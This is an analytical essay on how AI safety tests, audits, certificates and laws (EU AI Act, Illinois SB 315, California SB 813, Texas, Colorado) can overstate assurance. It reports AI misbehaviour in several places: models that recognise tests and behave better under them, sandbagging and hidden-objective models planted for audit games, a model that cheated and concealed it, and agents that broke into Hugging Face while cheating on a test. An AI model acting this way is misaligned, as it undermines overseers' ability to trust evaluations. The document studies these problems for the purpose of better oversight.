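Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it has recognized a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and notes that a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to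 assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Li and colleagues directly measured how well AI models recognize tests. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. In a random pair of one test record and one real record, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

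Their measure is immature too. The choice of questions could change a model's result by up to 8 percentage points, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The answers also depended on which AI had produced the record, as every model rated sessions with Claude models as more like real use.

Li and colleagues did not study whether models that can recognize a test when asked also notice one unprompted and behave better as a result. They do cite experiments in which models' safety-related behavior changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness. Awareness can therefore affect behavior, but no one can yet say by how much in a particular test.

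A safety test could be badly misleading even if the model recognizes only some of the scenarios as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, and a safety test has 200 scenarios. If the model behaved the same way in the test, it would get through without a lapse about once in 28,000 attempts. If it had a 90% chance of recognizing each scenario and behaved perfectly in those it recognized, it would get through 37% of the time. If it recognized every scenario, it would always get through, even if the test had more scenarios.

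This makes a clean result hard to interpret. METR noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had evidently caught the problems. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A laboratory testing card terminals has no such reason to worry when it finds fewer faults than it did the year before.

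### Searching for planted flaws

The web shop trial tested card scanners on planted faults, so their results could be checked against a known answer. AI researchers test auditors the same way. They train a flaw into a model and ask the auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to a later paper with several Anthropic authors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. An outside certifier may well lack it too. With only four teams, the result is also consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the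 same flaw.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide an ability, which would let a dangerous model pass a capability test. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on tests than they could, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They flagged all three honest models and one sandbagger but cleared the other sandbagger, so they classified only one of the five models correctly.

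With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of five right, still worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from an easier practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. The sandbagging models may also have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because the other team trained them to escape detection.

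The largest experiment replaces the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, across 56 models, then trained the models not to disclose them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

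The next table counts an audit that misses the flaw as a pass. As in the earlier vendor example, the buyer is 60% confident before the audit that the model is sound, and 95% of sound models pass.

| Audit | Flaws found | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, models that learned the flaw from documents, with weaker training against confessing | 86.6% | 91% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 77% |
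| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 69% |
| Average tool, models that learned it from sample conversations, with stronger training against confessing | 22.2% | 65% |

These beliefs are optimistic. The agent always gave ten guesses, so it never cleared a model. A real auditor would also have to decide which guesses were true. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment can't show how many sound models an audit would wrongly fail. The 95% is an assumption, and in the sandbagging game the auditors failed every honest model.

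The range in the table matters more than any single row, because the same audit can be strong or nearly worthless depending on how the model acquired its flaw. An auditor of a real product doesn't know how that happened. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing audit tools on only one kind of model risks "building false confidence".

A larger question is whether planted flaws resemble the ones that AI models develop on their own. Thieves exploit SQL injection faults like those in the web shop every day. There is no comparable record of hidden goals that arise naturally in AI models, so nobody knows whether the 14 planted behaviors are realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues think their flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on one narrow behavior changes only a small part of the model. A high detection rate therefore shows that auditors can find the flaws people think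 to plant, but not whether they can find natural ones.

### Which tests are better validated

Capability tests with answers that anyone can check are the most mature. A review found and fixed errors in the FrontierMath set, and ARC Prize tested its games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every one. A model that solves such a problem without having seen it before and without cheating has the ability being tested.

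Failing a capability test is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. The model may have had a poor harness, the test may have rejected a good answer, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Astra's score of 62.7% looked like the limit of its ability until ARC Prize changed the harness. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, but a safety certificate needs evidence that it is safe.

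METR's time-horizon estimates are less reliable for the newest models, but METR publishes confidence intervals and says when its tasks can no longer measure a model reliably. This disclosure makes the estimates more useful to a relying party than a precise score from an unaudited test.

Audits of the AuditBench type are ahead of other tests of safe behavior because researchers have measured how often they miss a known flaw. The miss rates are high, but a buyer can use them in the formula. A harmlessness score with a contested definition, no error rate and scenarios that the model can recognize gives the buyer no figure to use. Such a score could currently support a certificate that the model behaved well in those scenarios, with a stated harness and on a stated date, but not a certificate that the model is safe.

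## What AI certificates cover and what the law gives for them

AI companies already show certificates to their customers, but most of these don't depend on safety scores. A buyer is likely to see three kinds, and only one involves testing what the AI does.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization must assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people, put someone in charge, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does. The standard lists 38 controls, but the organization can leave some out if it explains why, and it decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give a dangerous answer. For the certificate Anthropic announced in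 January 2025, the auditor examined how the company manages AI safety, but a reader of the announcement could easily have concluded that the auditor had found its model, Claude, to be safe.

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents, programs that act for a user, for example by issuing refunds. An auditor reviews the vendor's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data or otherwise misbehave. The vendor must repeat the tests at least every three months to keep the certificate. AIUC-1 examines the agent's behavior, but only in the vendor's setup and under the attacks the testers chose. If a buyer gives the agent new instructions or connects it to another database, the buyer is running a setup that the AIUC-1 tests did not cover.

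The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, also offers insurance for AI agents. An insurer has good reason to want demanding tests because it pays for failures. But it can also profit from insuring a risky agent by charging more or capping payouts, so an insurance policy doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

A SOC 2 report on an AI company covers the same kinds of controls as any other SOC 2 report. The auditor might check who can read customers' conversations, or whether the company deletes them on time. One optional category, processing integrity, could mislead AI buyers in particular, because its name suggests that it covers whether a chatbot's answers are true. The criteria don't set an accuracy rate for those answers.

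Suppose the clinics in the SOC 2 example want an AI agent to book appointments, and worry that it will tell one patient about another's. ISO/IEC 42001 certification would show that the vendor has a process for considering such risks, and a SOC 2 report would show how the vendor controls its staff's access to the records. Only the AIUC-1 tests might include asking the agent for another patient's appointment, and even a clean result could be weak evidence that the agent is safe. An agent that leaks a record in 1 of every 500 hostile attempts has a 67% chance of getting through 200 attempts without a leak. If it then faced 10,000 such attempts a year, it would leak about 20 records. There seems to be no published false-pass rate for any of the three certificates.

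### Four kinds of legal effect

A duty to be audited requires a company to hire an auditor and may give it nothing in return. A duty to disclose requires it to publish or hand over information. A presumption makes the other side prove that the company broke the rules, and a liability defense defeats a claim even if the company broke them. A duty to be audited is not a "safe harbor", though companies and their lawyers sometimes use that term for any of these. The table sorts the main laws and agreements on AI, as of October 2026.

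| Law or agreement | Kind | Test or standard behind it | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Presumption | Harmonized European standards | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to be audited and duty to disclose | The developer's own safety framework, checked under "generally accepted auditing standards" | None |
| California SB 813 | None of the four; an audit counts as evidence | Methods that each verifier proposes | None |
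| California AB 1405 | Duty to disclose, which falls on auditors | Whatever standards the auditor applies | None required |
| Texas AI law | Liability defense against the state, plus a presumption of little effect | Testing, feedback, state guidelines, or internal review under a risk framework | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duty to disclose | No test | Not applicable |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise to be audited | None in its reported terms | None |

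### The European presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The requirements include risk management, data and human oversight, but they are broad. Accuracy, for example, has to be "appropriate". Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a system follows one, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

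A standard gains this effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses whether the text satisfies its request and the Act.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

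The first draft standard for the AI Act to reach public comment was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. At that time the Official Journal listed no standards for the Act, and the two European standards bodies aimed to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. A company gets no presumption of conformity with the Act by following a draft or ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is built around an organization's own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people a product affects, so the European bodies are writing their own quality management standard.

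Slow progress on standards was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27. It moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

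An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the system doesn't follow the standard, or that it breaks the Act's requirements anyway. Suppose the maker of a hiring program follows a standard on bias, but the authority's own test shows that the program rejects qualified older applicants far more often than younger ones. Following the standard would not be enough to show that the program complies. The presumption also doesn't cover any requirement the standard leaves out. A member state or the European Parliament can object to the standard, and if the Commission then withdraws the reference to it, every company loses the presumption at once. Authorities can also order changes to a system that fully complies but still endangers people.

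A provider can get the presumption without a certificate. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own system and then attaches the CE mark. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and regulated products. A buyer who sees the mark on a hiring program can therefore assume that the provider did the assessment, unless the documents name an outside assessor. The presumption concerns the Act's own requirements, so it doesn't decide whether a rejected applicant can claim compensation under other laws.

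General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties and a separate code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can use the code to show that they meet those duties until a harmonized standard exists. Signing it does not give them a presumption of conformity, nor does it show whether a hiring program built on the model meets the high-risk rules.

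### What the Illinois auditor examines

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and that its law goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. The developer writes the framework and defines the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied"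 with the law's requirements, which include following that framework.

This resembles SOC 2, where the company also chooses its own controls. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and describe its own methods, but doesn't have to test a model. The act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to gather evidence and report on it, but not how well a test for bioweapons knowledge should work.

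Such an audit can still reduce risk. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that its test finds dangerous, and the test misses 40% of dangerous models. If the developer skips the test a quarter of the time, 55% of its dangerous models will reach the public. An auditor who makes sure the test is always run lowers this to 40%, but no lower. Readers who learn only that the developer passed its audit may not realize that 40% of its dangerous models would still be released.

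The act's rules on independence are stricter than the custom in most of the regimes described earlier. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it every year. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with the names of the people involved in the audit, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. It can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, which could make the work harder for anyone to check later.

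The developer gets no protection from lawsuits in return. Under the act, its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Someone injured by a model can still sue, and the developer can offer the audit as ordinary evidence of care. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The act does treat a developer as compliant in one situation, when it chooses to follow federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, including equivalent audits, but this satisfies only the Illinois act.

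One clause could directly limit false assurance by barring developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If a developer advertised a clean audit as proof that its model could not cause a catastrophe, the attorney general could seek a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### California's verifiers and registered auditors

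An early version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if its model held a certificate from a state-approved private body at the time of the injury (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An injured person usually has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have mainly affected settlements and jury instructions.

The law that the governor approved on September 9, 2026 is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which makes the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to how American courts already treat compliance. The clause should make it harder to exclude an audit as irrelevant, although a judge can still exclude relevant evidence that would mislead the jury. It doesn't require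 the audit's result to be favorable, so an injured person could also use it to show the jury an audit that found serious faults.

The law creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to use them, but Senator Jerry McNerney said in a press release from his office that the law establishes independent evaluations "to help ensure that the technology remains safe".

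Applicants for the designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law requires the state to set criteria for the auditors by January 2028 and to consider existing standards in doing so. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often a proposed method passes a dangerous model, though the state could make this one of its criteria. In the meantime, two designated organizations could use very different tests, so a buyer would have to compare the tests.

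CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law must first register with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who had a major role in the audited work as an employee of the audited company during the previous 12 months.

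On the registration form, auditors explain the basis of "any claims" they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. This is the closest any of these American laws comes to requiring an error rate, but an auditor that makes no such claims has nothing to explain. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess. That would be valuable to buyers, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards instead.

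### The Texas defense and Colorado's repeal

Texas has a real liability defense, but it rewards companies for finding violations and gives them nothing for passing a test. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), which has applied to AI since January 2026, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- from feedback by a developer, user or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
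- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave
- by following a state agency's guidelines
- through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk framework

The law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* describes the fourth item as a defense for any company that substantially complies with such a framework. On that reading, a company would escape liability even if a journalist discovered the violation. The statute's wording doesn't support this reading, because the statute mentions the framework only as a condition for relying on an internal review.

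The NIST profile lists suggested actions for managing risk and has no pass mark. The statute doesn't define how much of the profile a company must follow to comply "substantially". ISO/IEC 42001 may count as another recognized framework, in which case a certificate would be useful evidence of compliance. But the company would still need to show that its own review had found the violation.

The defense is also narrow. It applies only when the state's attorney general sues under this law, so it doesn't protect a company from an injured person's negligence claim. Most of the law's prohibitions on companies cover intentional acts, such as building a system meant to encourage suicide, and a company seems unlikely to discover its own intentions through testing.

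Texas law also presumes that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". The company needs no certificate or test to get this presumption. However, nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, so the presumption has almost nothing to apply to. It may be left over from an earlier proposal that included such a duty.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given ISO/IEC 42001 a clearer legal role. A company that found and corrected a violation could have used its compliance with that standard, or with NIST's risk framework, as part of a defense. But the state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so any guide that still recommends ISO certification for the Colorado defense is out of date.

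The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

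### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

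The promise of an outside auditor does not specify what the auditor would examine. The auditor could report on who approves a release, which would resemble the Illinois audit, or could test the models directly. The two reports would support very different conclusions, but either could lead to a headline that a company had "passed its White House audit".

The accord creates no presumption and no defense. A company that never hires an auditor breaks its promise, and the accord sets no penalty for that. But if the company falsely told customers it had been audited, the FTC could pursue it for deception, as it did when TRUSTe skipped the recertifications it had promised.

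## Writing an AI test standard whose certificate does not overstate

A standards body can certify AI systems for safety with today's tests, wait for better tests, or publish test results without a pass mark.

The case for certifying now is that an early standard creates habits and minimum duties long before the tests are perfect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory outside testing in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency that can block a dangerous model. According to The Decoder, he compares this to mandatory aircraft inspections. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) says outsiders could check companies' safety policies more easily if the conditions that trigger safety measures were clearer. It also notes that NIST has listed shared testing practices for AI as urgently needed and ready for standardization.

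The case for waiting is that a pass mark on a poor test misleads people. Nobody yet knows how to make AI evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that simple choices in designing a test of a system's values can greatly change the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) still found "virtually no established standards of best practice".

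Publishing results without a pass mark informs people while the methods improve. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released the results of testing each other's models, which Anthropic hoped would help the methods mature. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models did especially well on some tests for scheming (covertly working against their developers) and especially badly on others. With a pass mark, the verdict would have depended on which tests the drafters chose. OpenAI also has a web page of safety results that it promised to update after each launch, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The weakness of such reports is that the company decides what to publish.

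The best course is probably to start standardizing how companies test and report, and to certify only narrow claims for which somebody has measured how often the test misses a fault. This fits NIST's view, because a shared testing practice doesn't need a pass mark. Waiting for perfect tests isn't realistic when vendors can already buy certificates such as AIUC-1.

### The claim, the version and the threat

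Suppose the clinics that wanted an AI booking agent are considering Brindle Desk, an invented product, and still worry that it will reveal one patient's appointment to another patient.

"Safe" is a poor claim to certify, because no test result could establish it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. For example, Brindle could claim that its agent resists attempts to learn about another patient's appointment. But developers who write their own claims can choose easy ones, as vendors can under Common Criteria, so the standard should list the claims that developers have to address for each type of product.

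The certificate then has to identify the system: the model, its instructions, the tools and data it can use, and safeguards such as a filter that blocks certain answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an AI company runs many versions at once, some made for a single customer with different guardrails. In more thorough audits, they want the auditor to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with their joint tests. Results from such tests show what might happen if the safeguards fail, but they don't describe the product customers get. A standard can require results with the safeguards relaxed and with them in place, clearly labeled.

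The drafters must also specify the threat and the intended use. For Brindle Desk, the attacker could be defined as anyone who can send it a message in English and is willing to spend an hour trying. That definition excludes a dishonest receptionist with a database password, and the certificate should state this exclusion.

### Planting flaws to check the test

Before anyone relies on the test, someone other than the assessor should organize a trial of it on agents with known flaws. The organizers could build 20 booking agents with planted weaknesses, such as one that reveals an appointment to anybody who claims to be the patient's husband, and mix them with 20 sound ones. The assessor would then test all 40 without knowing which ones are flawed.

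If 4 of the 20 flawed agents pass, the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. If 20 of 100 flawed agents pass, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. The organizers should also plant leaks in the records of test sessions, since the person or software scoring them may miss some leaks.

Organizers should break down the results by type of flaw. AuditBench showed that detection can depend heavily on how the model acquired its flaw, so an average could hide a type of flaw that the test nearly always misses. Organizers will also have to keep the planted flaws secret and replace them regularly, or vendors will prepare for them. Some of the planted flaws should copy real incidents, since invented ones may be unrealistic.

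### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the assessor makes 300 independent attempts to make Brindle Desk reveal another patient's appointment, and all of them fail. If the agent's true leak rate is p per attempt, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, and lower for any higher rate. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound.

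A rate of 1% can still be far too high. If strangers made 10,000 such attempts a year, a leak rate just under the bound would mean nearly 100 leaks. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 runs without a leak.

The bound also rests on assumptions that often fail in AI testing. The table shows how it changes when one of them is wrong.

| What happened in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt |
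|---|---|
| All 300 attempts were independent and correctly scored | 1.0% |
| The scorer notices only two of every three leaks | 1.5% |
| There were really 30 scripts, each repeated ten times, and the agent always reacts to a script in the same way | 9.5% |
| The agent recognizes 90% of attempts as tests and behaves perfectly in those | 9.9% when it doesn't recognize a test |
| The agent recognizes every attempt as a test | None |

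Nor does the bound cover conditions the assessor didn't try. Any number of clean runs in English leaves the leak rate in Spanish unknown.

Vendors that are allowed to repeat a test can also get a clean result by luck. An agent that leaks in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a leak, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The certificate should therefore list every earlier attempt.

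Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that leaks once in 500 attempts, one-fifth of the bound, would fail the test 45% of the time. If the standard instead required 1,000 attempts and allowed up to four leaks, the bound would be about 0.9% and this agent would pass 95% of the time. That test would be more accurate, though a health regulator may find it awkward to defend a rule that tolerates four leaks.

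### Assessor, publication and expiry

The scheme should assign the assessor and pay them from a common fund, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed. Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend financially on the companies they audit.

The assessor should publish the number of attempts, the failures and a list of anything it could not examine. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on material that readers could not see. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

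They also warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the "live certification" they propose, each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, and its status drops when one of them changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new assessment, so the drafters have to decide. For Brindle Desk, the certificate could expire after six months, or earlier if:

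- Brindle replaces or retrains the model
- Brindle or the clinic changes the agent's instructions, tools, data or safeguards
- somebody finds a serious flaw in the test
- the agent leaks an appointment in real use, in a way the test was supposed to cover

A vendor that changes something every week can't pay for a full assessment each time. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the 300 attempts automatically after small changes, with some new scripts each time, and to do a full assessment when the vendor switches to a new model.

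A flaw in the test affects every certificate based on it. If certificates had depended on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended and then rejected, buyers would have needed a warning covering all those certificates at once. The scheme should keep a public register of the test version each certificate used.

### Two certificates for one booking agent

Here is the certificate Brindle's sales team would like:

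> We certify that Brindle Desk is safe for use in healthcare. Valid until October 2029.

And here is one that the test could support:

> From October 5 to 16, 2026, Norwell Laboratory made 300 attempts, each with a different script, to get the agent Brindle Desk 2.3.1 to reveal one patient's appointment to another person. No attempt succeeded. For attempts of this kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is 1% per attempt. The agent had its standard instructions, access to a test database and its answer filter switched on. On September 14, version 2.3.0 failed the same test with 4 leaks in 300 attempts. In a trial of the test itself, it passed 4 of 20 agents with planted weaknesses and 19 of 20 sound ones. We did not test attacks by clinic staff, messages in languages other than English, or other databases. We do not know whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes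 a test. The scheme assigned and paid the laboratory. This certificate expires on April 16, 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, data or safeguards, or if the scheme withdraws the test.

A clinic can use the rates in the longer version to calculate how much a pass should raise its confidence in the agent, which it can't do with the short version. If the clinic is 60% confident beforehand that the agent is adequate, a pass raises that to 88%. Because the trial included only 20 flawed agents, uncertainty in the false-pass rate alone leaves a range of 77% to 96%.

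The longer version is also harder to advertise, and Brindle will shorten it if it can. The standard should therefore also prescribe a short form, perhaps "No leaks in 300 test attempts, version 2.3.1, English only", and forbid any other abbreviation.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An assessor who has a few weeks and access only to the model can't support the same conclusions as one who has spent years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels assumed major investment soon after January 2026.

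| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and limited internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
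| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. The most useful column lists what each audit can miss, information that few certificates include. The audits also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a test of the released product would leave out.

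Buyers could easily misread the levels the way they misread those of Common Criteria. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. "AAL-3 certified" would therefore be meaningless without the auditor's conclusion next to it.

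The levels also depend on access, time and independence rather than measured error rates. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to confirm that the company ran them as described. An exact repeat will probably miss most of the dangerous models that the original tests missed. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is suitably modest, but a reader would still need to know how many attempts the testers made and how often such testing finds an ability that exists. Each level should come with results from testing for deliberately planted flaws.

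Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. To their credit, they concede that an engagement at AAL-1, one of the lower levels, would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower development of AI capabilities. His plan began with giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step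 Plan*).

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can see things that no test of a finished model would reveal. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. If the model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, those records are one of the few places where the misbehavior could show up.

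The companies' commitments so far vary widely. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms. In November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with its own assignment, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detail is available about Apollo Research's part, which Apollo describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

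| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Limited to an agreed scope, with no access to the staff's internal messages |
| Conversations | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be involved if others approach the team |
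| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, under which nothing would be off limits.

The assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover misbehaving models, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Apparently none covers the basic check in Amodei's plan of whether the company follows its own safety practices. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the program was far from the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both points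 are fair, but the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI has to approve whom the assessors talk to.

Transluce, a research lab, will examine what OpenAI's own alignment tests fail to cover, which could help directly with the problem of immature tests. If Transluce plants flaws and publishes how many of them the tests detect, buyers will know the tests' error rate.

People could easily treat the phrase "embedded evaluators" as a mark of assurance. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But regulators have legal powers and banks can't choose their examiners, whereas AI companies invite and select their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint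 business group.

An on-site examination isn't necessarily thorough. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details. A standard should therefore let a company advertise its evaluators only if it also states what they examined, when, and what they found.

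### Legal benefits for validated tests

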